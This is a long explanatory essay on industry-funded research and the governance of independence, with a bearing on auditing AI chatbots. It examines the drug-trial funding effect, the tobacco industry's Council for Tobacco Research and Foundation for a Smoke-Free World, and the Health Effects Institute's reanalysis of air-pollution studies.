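# Independent AI research paid for by developers: models from other fields, their governance problems and lessons for auditing chatbots

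## Why companies pay for outside research on their own products, and how payment can bias it

Industry-funded research is research on a product or its effects that the product's maker pays for. It is common. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to the economist Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). Tobacco companies, car makers and social media platforms have also paid outside scientists. More recently, AI developers, the companies that build and sell or release AI models, have begun to pay outsiders to study how safe their models are and how chatbots affect their users.

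Companies pay for outside research for several reasons. Drug companies need evidence to get regulators' approval, and after approval they run further trials partly to give their sales staff something to cite. Some companies presumably want to learn about a danger before it comes up in court. Outside research is also more credible than in-house research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that supports academics can gain the appearance of legitimacy while keeping some control over what those academics study.

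A government may regulate a company based on evidence about its product, but the company holds the data needed to produce that evidence, and much of the money to fund the research. Digital products make this worse. An epidemiologist could study smokers without asking a cigarette company for help, but a researcher who wants to know what a chatbot told teenagers last month has to ask the developer or find the teenagers and ask them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that only AI companies can see: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data that shaped a model's behaviour after its initial training, and the results of internal tests.

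### Four kinds of control

Companies use the word "independent" loosely, so it has a narrow meaning here. The payer is whoever supplies the money, whether by gift, contract, levy or fee. Research is independent if the payer cannot decide what researchers study, who studies it, what data they use, or whether the results are published. These four criteria apply to every case that follows, from cigarettes to chatbots.

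- Money. Can the payer stop, shrink or decline to renew the funding after an unwelcome finding?
- Questions and researchers. Who sets the agenda, and who picks the people?
- Data. Who collects the records, cleans them and decides which ones outsiders see? Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*. In exactly one of them did academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.
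- Publication. Can the payer veto, edit or delay a report?

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. A contractual right to publish does little good if the payer chose the question and supplied a doctored dataset. A firewall is a rule or a separate body that keeps payers out of the choice, conduct and review of studies. It can protect the choice of question, the data and the right to publish, but still leave the payer in control of next year's budget.

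How payment can bias research also depends on what kind of body receives the money. A grant fund passes it on to outside researchers who run their own studies, so its payers can do the most damage by influencing who gets funded. A research institute has its own name and agenda and produces studies over many years. It has a reputation to defend but also salaries to pay, and a payer who dislikes a finding can threaten both. An auditor judges whether a particular company's product or conduct meets stated criteria. Because those criteria largely fix the question in advance, the remaining disputes are over who picks the auditor and how much the auditor gets to see.

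### The funding effect

Company-funded studies have been found to favour the company more often than other studies do, a pattern called the funding effect. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers usually disclose who paid for a trial and trials are similar enough to compare.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated the standard review of that evidence, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews in medicine. They gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors, and pooled the comparisons where they could. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the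 others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 63 or 64 in every 100 sponsored studies did.

That effect is moderate, but Lundh and colleagues could not trace it to bad methods. Sponsored studies did no worse than others on random allocation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). This should worry anyone who relies on quality checks, because a reader using the usual checklist would probably have passed a sponsored trial.

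The review's evidence is weakest on harms, the question that matters most for safety research. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The harms estimate came from four papers, and its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with sponsored studies reporting reassuring harm results about a third less often than other studies or nearly three times as often. The review's well-known numbers are about whether drugs work, and we can learn almost nothing from them about whether sponsors' studies understate injuries.

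Companies might also get favorable results simply because they test better drugs. Different funders often pay for trials of the same two drugs, so Oostrom checked this explanation by comparing those trials. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials against its rival Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding. Across double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same comparators without that sponsorship (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35).

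The innocent explanation is only partly right. Companies did test more effective drugs, and they also chose weaker comparison drugs, but the gap remained after Oostrom held both constant. Most of it arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and it shrank when she added unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Registration is cheap and seems to have helped, but other reforms happened around the same time and all the drugs were psychiatric, so the evidence for it as a cure is limited.

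Tobacco is the extreme case. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings and found 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. They then examined what distinguished the reviews that found it harmless. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reports that 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13%). Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* gives an odds ratio of 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, after adjusting for the reviews' quality, peer review, topic and year. The industry tie was the only factor that had a statistically significant association with the conclusion.

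The BMJ's reporter mistakenly turned this odds ratio into "88 times more likely". Odds are not probabilities, and 94 per cent is about seven times 13 per cent, which is still a large difference. The interval is so wide because only two industry-affiliated reviews reached the other conclusion. The finding that quality made no difference is also uncertain. The interval for quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, so a sample of this size could hardly have settled the matter. The design also cannot separate authors whom the money persuaded from authors whom the industry sought out because they already agreed with it.

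### Routes of influence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a technology company can shape the evidence on its products, and they stress that the methods seldom involve fraud.

A company's simplest tactic is to bury internal research. A company is often the first to notice that its product does harm. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists made accurate projections of global warming, which the company kept to itself. Technology companies routinely collect data on their users, so they probably come across harm more often than most companies, and their researchers typically sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also alleged that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data on children who used its virtual-reality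 headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. When a company avoids gathering data on harm, the suppression is hard to detect because there is no data to leak.

A company can also publish selectively. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts at once. This may well be true, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed, and it seems unlikely that the company's first attempt succeeded.

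A study's design can bias its results even when the researchers publish everything. Researchers at Twitter (now X) tested whether notes written by users slowed the spread of misleading posts, but measured the drop in engagement only from the moment a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Experiments in which people give up a platform for a few weeks have a similar weakness. Depression or extremism that took years to develop may not fade in a month, so a null result is weak evidence against long-term harm.

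Companies can also fund research selectively, for example by paying for sound studies of something other than their product. Coca-Cola has funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), the tobacco industry's research council steered grants towards the basic science of cancer. Such research may be valuable, but it also draws attention away from the product.

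Selective access is the route most specific to technology. Platforms have closed most of the data they once opened to researchers in general. X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. A company that still shares data can choose its partners, as Meta has with academics. Those partners then have larger datasets than their rivals, and top journals favor larger datasets. AI companies can do the same. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with these companies typically limit access tightly and require company approval before publication.

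The same study looked at generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use. The universities' share was just 6%, so commercial caution alone doesn't seem to explain the gap in research. Lack of data probably explains some of the universities' low share, because academics cannot easily study deployed systems without access to their records.

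### Industrial selection

A company can bias a research field even when every researcher in it is honest, by funding those whose methods already tend to favour the company. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner made this argument in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), and this kind of bias is now called industrial selection.

Suppose twenty research groups study whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. Ten run short experiments in which some teenagers stop using the chatbot for two weeks, and the other ten follow users for two years. Both methods are respectable, since the short experiments use random assignment and the long studies can catch slow effects. Suppose also that the harm is real but slow, so that 20% of the short experiments detect it and 60% of the long studies do. Each group publishes two studies a year.

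| | Short experiments | Long studies | Share of all studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company grants | 20 studies, 4 find harm | 20 studies, 12 find harm | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Grants triple the output of the ten short-experiment groups | 60 studies, 12 find harm | 20 studies, 12 find harm | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Five long-study groups switch method and win grants too | 90 studies, 18 find harm | 10 studies, 6 find harm | 24 of 100 (24%) |

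The company's grants have multiplied the favourable results, so a minister who asks what most studies show will get a more comforting and less accurate answer than before. This happens even though the company attached no conditions, nobody hid a result or slanted a conclusion, and every author could have disclosed the grant in full. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner add in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) that a company can strengthen the effect by publicising those favourable results.

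Holman and Bruner's historical example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues retell it, companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent because of that funding.

Something similar could happen in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined industry ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recently enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry support, measured in years of funding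 or collaboration per company. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. These figures don't measure bias directly. A paper about Facebook counts towards the 49% even if its only industry tie is that an author recently worked with a Microsoft employee, and Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that the money influenced which topics were studied.

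Holman and Bruner argue that independent money, the natural remedy, can make the problem worse without further restrictions. In the invented case, the groups running short experiments would have much stronger publication records, so a public funder that rewards those records would add its grants to the company's. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) consider allocating research money at random instead, which would at least stop past company support from attracting future public support.

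### The case for taking the money

Defenders of industry funding can argue that it is fair. A company that profits from a product that may be hurting people should pay to find out whether it is, just as polluters should pay for their pollution. If the company doesn't pay, taxpayers will.

They can also point to the size of public budgets. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage clinical trial. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that US federal grants for the study of misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of Meta's money presumably went on building products, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but one per cent of it would have been $438 million. Company-funded research is not necessarily poor, either. *Collaboration or Corporate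 Capture?* (2023) cites a finding by Gulbrandsen and Smeby that industry-funded academics publish more, and that the funding lets them take on more novel questions (though productive academics may also attract more of the funding).

Only the company can give outside researchers access to its data. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the researchers most suspicious of industry influence, do not call for a complete separation of companies and academics, partly because collaboration can give researchers data they would otherwise never see.

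The arguments from fairness and small budgets justify making companies pay, but not letting them choose the researchers or see the results first. A tax would satisfy both arguments. The argument from data is harder to answer, because a company with no say over the money still holds the records. A law can require the company to share them, and the European Union's Digital Services Act has created a legal basis for this with online platforms. But the company's own staff would still prepare the records, and outsiders often have nothing to check them against.

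## The tobacco industry's research council: a scientific board that did not make research independent

For more than forty years, American cigarette companies paid for medical research through a council with an eminent scientific board and a written guarantee of academic freedom. Most of its grant holders seem to have been free to publish what they found. But the companies set the council's purpose and annual budget, and they also paid for separate projects that needed their lawyers' approval and never went before the board.

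Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses and growers' groups founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in January 1954, and it became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a medical paper had confirmed the link in 1950. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), the public relations executive John W. Hill convinced the companies' heads to support science rather than shun it, because they could use research to create doubt. They announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, and promised it a board of scientists from outside the industry.

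### Grants the companies did not need to control

The best case for the Council comes from its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, who testified for the cigarette companies when the US government sued them for racketeering. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* (2005), he described a programme much like a public funder's. The Council had no laboratories of its own. It awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions, and it spent about $317 million in all, including a few research contracts and fellowships. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, had been president of the University of Michigan and had run what is now the American Cancer Society. Five of the fifteen board members in 1998 belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The board rated the applications, the scientific director followed its advice closely,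 and grantees published without asking permission. (Contractors had less freedom, because the Council could comment on their manuscripts and had some control over when they published.)

McAllister was a consultant to the dissolved Council when he testified, so he had reasons to judge its research favourably. But Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute and an opponent of the Council, also thought that its money "supports good research". In 1986 he made one of his staff resign from the Council's board because the institute opposed any programme that could benefit the tobacco industry.

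Much of that research had little to do with cigarettes. In 1984 the Council gave $120,000 to Harold Varmus, later a Nobel laureate, to study how certain genes promote tumours. The work was valuable, but its results could not have helped a smoker decide whether to quit. In 1994 the Council's chairman, James Glenn, told Congress that no more than 10% of its grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister explained that by smoking research Glenn meant such things as experiments with tobacco smoke and comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, and that scientists had done this work decades earlier. The Council had paid for some of it, including studies of mice that inhaled smoke.

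This defence creates a problem for the companies. If scientists had settled the matter decades earlier, the companies had no honest reason to keep telling smokers it was open. If it was still open, the Council should have been paying for more comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, an obvious way to settle it. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch, a wiki, reproduces from the court's opinion, a public relations specialist at the industry's lobby group described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", which included encouraging "objective scientific research". Excellent work on cancer genes suited this purpose well, since the companies could cite it as proof that they were looking for answers. Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, called the Council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy",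 according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*.

This kind of insurance works only if people believe in it, which may be why the companies interfered so little. In 1973 a Philip Morris scientist ranked some applications by "industry relevance", and McAllister later found no correlation between these rankings and the grants awarded. The following year a committee with members from all the companies recommended that the Council stay "independent of any industry supervision or control".

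The companies hardly needed to pressure the board to fund basic science. Their own scientists had helped choose its first members. Many later members worked on genes, viruses or the immune system, and they were the main source of names when a seat became vacant. Scientists tend to rate their own kind of work highly. This looks like industrial selection, except that the bias may have started with the people who judged the applications.

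The companies could also interfere. Their representatives were the Council's directors and set its annual budget, and until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. McAllister agreed that the companies "in effect owned" the Council and could have closed it at any time, though he was sure they had never used the budget to block a grant.

The tobacco companies came closest to direct control in 1978, when the Council's directors resolved that it could fund only projects its lawyer considered legally permissible. McAllister understood that the lawyer also worked for one or more of the companies. The lawyer warned the scientific board that research on the central nervous system could look like joint product development and so raise antitrust problems. Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the board, saw no antitrust issue in a proposed study of nicotine's effects on the nervous system, and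 was angry enough to consider leaving. The Council funded that study and went on supporting the researcher for eleven years, but for a few years the lawyer had been screening some of the applications most likely to bear on addiction.

### The lawyers' projects

From about 1966 the companies also used the Council to pay for "special projects". McAllister read the court a handwritten procedure from the Council's files. Under this procedure, someone identified only as "X" sent the Council a description of a project and its cost. If the scientific director approved, X then had to persuade the general counsels, the companies' chief lawyers. The researcher applied for the money only after the companies had agreed. The scientific board had no part in this process. The Council's records list 120 special projects, worth about $18 million, with the last payment made in 1990.

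The board had expected something else, because in December 1965 the scientific director had told its members that his staff would start special projects at their own discretion, and that he expected pilot studies and other short-term work. Outsiders learned even less, because the Council left the projects out of its annual reports. It asked the researchers to credit a "Special Project" in their papers, but some changed the wording and others did not mention the Council. A reader who saw only the Council's name could easily have assumed that the scientific board had approved the work.

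McAllister testified that special projects had no effect on the ordinary grants, but some of the documents he discussed suggest they did. In 1975 the scientific director told two board members that a grant application from a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had grown out of a special project that the Council had supported "at the instigation of the industry". In 1980 another applicant had already used special-project money for his preliminary work. Preliminary results help win grants, so the lawyers' choices could influence which applications reached the board and how strong they looked.

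The courts harshly criticized the special projects. In a dispute over access to documents, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) quoted an earlier opinion that the companies had selected the projects to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry". The Department of Justice (2003) then made the lawyers' role part of its racketeering case. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) discussed the projects under the heading of joint research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers", alongside the industry's efforts to develop witnesses. In a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she wrote that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake".

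The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler found the companies had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents, but that the government had not proved they deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. An appeals court largely upheld her ruling in 2009.

By then the Council had been closed for more than a decade. The companies agreed in May 1998 to dissolve it, in settling a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota, and repeated the commitment later that year in the Master Settlement Agreement with a larger group of states. That agreement also ended the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had funded work on passive smoking. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that Kessler's ruling later barred US tobacco companies from recreating such bodies in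 form or function.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

These rulings and settlements did not bind Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States. In September 2017 it became the sole funder of a new non-profit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Heated tobacco products* reports that the company pledged $80 million a year for twelve years, or almost $1 billion. Derek Yach, who had once run the World Health Organization's anti-smoking programme, announced the foundation, according to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*.

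The Foundation's defenders could point to its 2018 pledge agreement, which described it as "free from influence" by the company. A twelve-year commitment is also much better protection than the yearly budget the Council had depended on. The Foundation concentrated on tobacco harm reduction, which means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco that may do them less damage. This was a legitimate subject, because many smokers fail to quit and somebody ought to find out whether these products help them.

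Critics replied that the company had made the most important decision, what to study, before the Foundation awarded its first grant. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) found that the pledge agreement made the money conditional on research into harm reduction rather than tobacco control more broadly. Philip Morris International sells heated tobacco and does not profit from higher cigarette taxes or plain packaging, which the Foundation's grantees had little reason to study. Even if the company never spoke to any researcher, its money would produce a large literature on the one response to smoking from which the company could profit.

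The guarantee also became weaker. In 2020 the two sides changed "free from influence" to "free from improper influence", and added that the Foundation could exchange information with the company to advance its purpose. Legg and colleagues concluded that the company was exerting influence and reserved the right to exert more. A charitable reader might say that every funder has some influence and that the new wording was just more honest. The change is good evidence that the company reserved the right to exert more influence, but weak evidence that it was already exerting any.

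Their wider comparison is less convincing than their reading of the contract. They collected more than 700 documents and other items over four years and checked them against a list of corporate tactics that two of them had helped to draw up. They found examples of all seven kinds of "safe" research on the list, meaning research that draws attention away from a product's harm or presents the industry's products as the solution. But the categories are broad enough to include research that someone with no industry money might also do. One example was a survey that asked smokers when they smoked and whether they had bought cigarettes with money they needed for food.

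Some cases are harder to excuse. The Foundation invited one of its grantees to review its paper on a publishing platform that lets authors invite their own reviewers. The grantee praised the paper without disclosing the connection, while the other reviewer asked for several revisions. The journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers on the global tobacco treaty, all by the Foundation's staff or grantees, and did not disclose that its editor-in-chief and guest editor both had financial links to the Foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine.

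Most of the public health world refused to take part. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada announced that they would not work with the Foundation. The World Health Organization turned down a proposal to collaborate in early 2019 and urged governments to do the same, according to *Public health round-up*. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the rejection entirely to the Foundation's funding and its role as an industry proxy, not to the merits of its arguments. This was probably the right response to the funding, but with the sceptics gone, the money was more likely to go to researchers who already favoured harm reduction.

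In 2023 the Foundation announced that it would accept no more tobacco money, and it later renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It describes itself as independent, and in one respect it is freer than before, because the company can no longer threaten to cut its funding. But STOP's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026), an analysis by an anti-tobacco campaign group, found that it still relies mainly on investment returns from the company's past payments. New contributions in 2025 came to $5,821. The number of grants fell from 60 in 2022 to 38 in 2025, and grant payments fell by more than half, to $13.1 million. STOP suggests that more researchers may be refusing the money, though a body with almost no new income would have to shrink anyway. Global Action's largest grantee in 2025 was a long-standing recipient that promotes harm reduction. That could equally reflect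 sincere belief or loyalty to a former funder, but either way the research agenda has continued after the company's payments ended.

### Safeguards on paper

The Council and the Foundation were both non-profits that promised independence in writing, funded outside researchers and had a respected figure from science or public health at their head. But in both cases the funders had a stake in the results and set the research agenda. The Council's mandate excluded research on cigarette design, so its grantees could not study whether the companies might have made a less deadly cigarette. The Foundation's funding depended on harm reduction.

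The Council had a board of experts who rated grants on their merits, and it promised grantees that they could publish. But no rule required the companies to send all their research money through that board, and the Council had no directors from outside the industry for most of its existence and no budget beyond the next year. The Foundation's twelve-year pledge should have fixed the budget problem, but within about two years the Foundation and its only funder had rewritten their agreement and weakened its promise of independence.

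## The Health Effects Institute: air-pollution research paid for by car makers and the US government

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston that funds studies of air pollution, has funders who usually want different answers, unlike the cigarette companies behind the Council for Tobacco Research, who all wanted the same one. Vehicle companies have traditionally supplied about half of HEI's core money, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates their exhaust, has supplied the rest. Since it opened in 1980, HEI has published several findings that were bad for car makers, and they still pay, which is why some people want to copy it for AI evaluation. The EPA has lately been the less reliable funder, supplying only about 30% of the core money in the year to June 2025.

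### Why car makers and their regulator set it up

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were already on bad terms, and each side used research mainly to defend its own position. Daniel Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, called the result "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Greenbaum was president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), so this is the institute's own account of its origins. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the car companies' chief executives looked for an alternative, and HEI opened in 1980. Its first chair, Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired, served until 2001.

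Both sides stood to gain from joint funding, because it would be hard for car makers to dismiss a study they had helped to pay for, or for the EPA to ignore one that suggested a rule was too strict.

### Two committees and a board

The funders' main power is over who sits on the board of directors. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both accept its members, though no current employee of a sponsor can join. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors.

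The Research Committee designs the calls for proposals, picks the winning studies and oversees the work. The Review Committee, whose members had no part in the studies, judges them once they are finished. HEI keeps the two committees separate because scientists who chose a study and supervised it for years have a stake in its success, even if they have no ties to car makers.

Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, told Congress that committee members cannot work for a sponsor and must not have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field. Past funding from industry or the EPA does not disqualify them, because a stricter rule would exclude some of the best experts. This is reasonable, but a board whose members both sides accepted decides who is objective, and it will probably avoid scientists whom either side strongly dislikes, including some who are right.

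HEI's publication rules are stricter than those of most journals. Researchers can publish their papers wherever they like, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing. HEI publishes that report free of charge, with a commentary by the Review Committee. These rules directly address the problem that Oostrom found in drug trials, where the sponsor's advantage came mostly from unpublished trials.

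The contracts also let HEI obtain all the data behind a study, and at least two biostatisticians take part in each review. Since the mid-1990s the board has encouraged HEI's researchers to put their data online, but it can arrange access for other scientists only when those researchers fully own the data, and many health records belong to hospitals and government agencies.

HEI also takes no position on policy. It will publish evidence that a pollutant kills people, but it will not tell the EPA where to set the limit. According to Greenbaum's 2022 presentation, the board worried that if HEI took a position, people could misread its later results as support for that position. The rule also makes it easier for two funders who disagree about regulation to support the same institute. Its drawback is that the scientists who know the evidence best cannot recommend policy through HEI. The rule is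 also hard to keep, because the Review Committee's commentaries discuss what a study implies for decisions.

### From a five-year plan to a published commentary

Research topics have to fit HEI's five-year plan, which HEI draws up after consulting the EPA, its industry sponsors and others. The current plan came out in April 2025 and runs to 2030. In 2025, for example, HEI invited applications to study errors in satellite measurements of air pollution. Under its new EPA grant, HEI expects to issue about one call for applications a year and to fund four to eight studies from each, according to the grant's entry on HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards.

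Outside experts first score the team's application. The Research Committee then reviews it and makes its choice, and the board gives final approval after checking how the committee ran the selection. The sponsors helped decide that satellites were worth studying, but they have no say in whether this team gets the money.

The research can then take years. HEI funded one study, led by Mark Goldberg at McGill University in Montreal, from July 1995 to June 1999. The main result, according to HEI's *Synopsis of Research Report 97*, was that people with heart failure and some other heart and lung conditions died at higher rates when particle pollution rose.

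When the satellite team submits its full report, the Review Committee will write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses and on how it fits with other research. HEI publishes the two together, as it did with Goldberg's study, so anyone who opens the report will see the criticism too. A company or campaign group can still quote the finding without it.

### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies

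HEI's best-known work was a check of two studies by other researchers. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported that adults in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26% higher than those in the least polluted. They suspected fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. Two years later Arden Pope and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger group recruited by the American Cancer Society. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these two studies to set its first national limits for fine particles.

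The limits could be expensive, and critics had plausible objections. For example, people in polluted cities might smoke more or exercise less, and the researchers might not have adjusted for this properly. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data. Harvard and the Cancer Society had promised participants confidentiality and considered the data their intellectual property.

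In April 1997 James Ware, a Harvard dean who had co-written the Six Cities study, asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it the data. The Cancer Society later did the same. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute carried out the work.

HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts, none of whom had worked on the studies, to run the project. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had publicly questioned this kind of evidence. A separate advisory board, with members from General Motors, Mobil and the American Lung Association, commented on the plans and early progress. Including critics meant they would have found it hard to claim that HEI had shut them out if the results held up.

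Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel checked the applicants for conflicts of interest, such as close ties to the original researchers, advocacy for or against the limits, or a role in writing the EPA's review of the science. It recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the board approved the choice in November 1997.

It took until March 1998 to agree on access to the data. The original researchers kept ownership. Krewski's team could use everything but had to work in a secure computing facility, protect participants' identities and return or destroy its copies at the end. It could not pass the data to anyone else without the original researchers' written consent. Those researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the reanalysis. Under these terms the data never became public, so everyone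 else had to trust the one vetted team that was given access.

The team began by auditing 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study, chosen at random. The records were mostly good, but both studies had programming errors. In the Six Cities study, an error had lost about 1% of the follow-up time, with the largest losses in two of the cleaner cities. In the Cancer Society study, errors had left out 5,421 deaths among women, almost a tenth of the total. Correcting the errors did not materially change the results.

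Krewski's team could not check some of the pollution records. The original database of air measurements for the Six Cities study no longer existed, and the Cancer Society researchers had relied on figures compiled by others, so they had never held the raw measurements. For the Cancer Society study, Krewski's team built a new pollution dataset from government records and got essentially the same results.

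The team then recalculated the main findings with the original data and methods. A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

| | Six Cities study | Cancer Society study |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Difference in fine particles, most to least polluted city | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre |
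| Relative risk of death, original | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk of death, recalculated | 1.28 | 1.18 |

This ruled out fraud and gross miscalculation, but the critics' stronger objections were about the methods, and repeating a flawed method gives the same wrong answer. The team therefore devoted much of its effort to sensitivity tests, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result changes.

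The reanalysis added information that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as exercise, lung function and marital status, but this barely changed the results. Accounting for changes in smoking and body weight over time also had little effect. Adjusting for most characteristics of the cities, such as income and the number of hospital beds, made no real difference either.

Other tests weakened the association. Pollution had fallen during the Six Cities study, and when the team allowed for this, the link between fine particles and death became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so 50 cities provide less evidence than 50 unrelated places would. Adjusting for this also weakened the association, although HEI's reviewers thought the team might have adjusted too much.

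The most awkward result was that sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, had its own association with death, and including it weakened the association with fine particles. Other pollutants in the same air might therefore have caused some of the effect attributed to the particles. The team also found that the association with fine particles was stronger among people who had not finished high school, which neither original study had reported.

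Krewski's team concluded that the original findings stood but that more than one pollutant was probably responsible. A special panel of the Review Committee agreed, and added that no single study of this kind could establish cause and effect. HEI published everything in July 2000, including the weaker results and the original researchers' comments. The report carries a notice that neither the EPA nor the private sponsors had reviewed its contents.

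The EPA had set its limits three years earlier, so the reanalysis tested a decision the agency had already made. The confirmation made the limits much harder to attack as bad science. HEI had timed the project for the EPA's next review of the limits, due in 2002. The agency did not finish that review until 2006, when it tightened the daily limit for fine particles and kept the annual limit unchanged.

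The reanalysis also changed the research. DieselNet reported that a later HEI study extended the follow-up of the Cancer Society's participants to 18 years. Pope, Burnett and colleagues published another long follow-up, and their team included two of the original authors and two members of Krewski's team. This suggests that the checkers had come to trust the data, but it also meant that they were no longer outsiders.

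HEI's work did not settle the political argument. In August 2013 the House of Representatives' science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the same two studies. Some of the critics probably wanted to defeat the limits whatever the data showed, but they had a fair point, because HEI had given them a trustworthy answer but no way to check it themselves.

The project was also a fairly mild test of the car makers, because the new limits affected power stations, steel mills and oil refineries as well as vehicles, and the evidence on sulphur dioxide largely implicated other industries. HEI's 2010 review of traffic pollution was a better test, because it found strong evidence that vehicle exhaust makes children's asthma worse. An HEI study published in February 2025 found that national exhaust rules had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against traffic jams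 had done little. Car makers helped pay for both the review and the study, and kept funding HEI afterwards.

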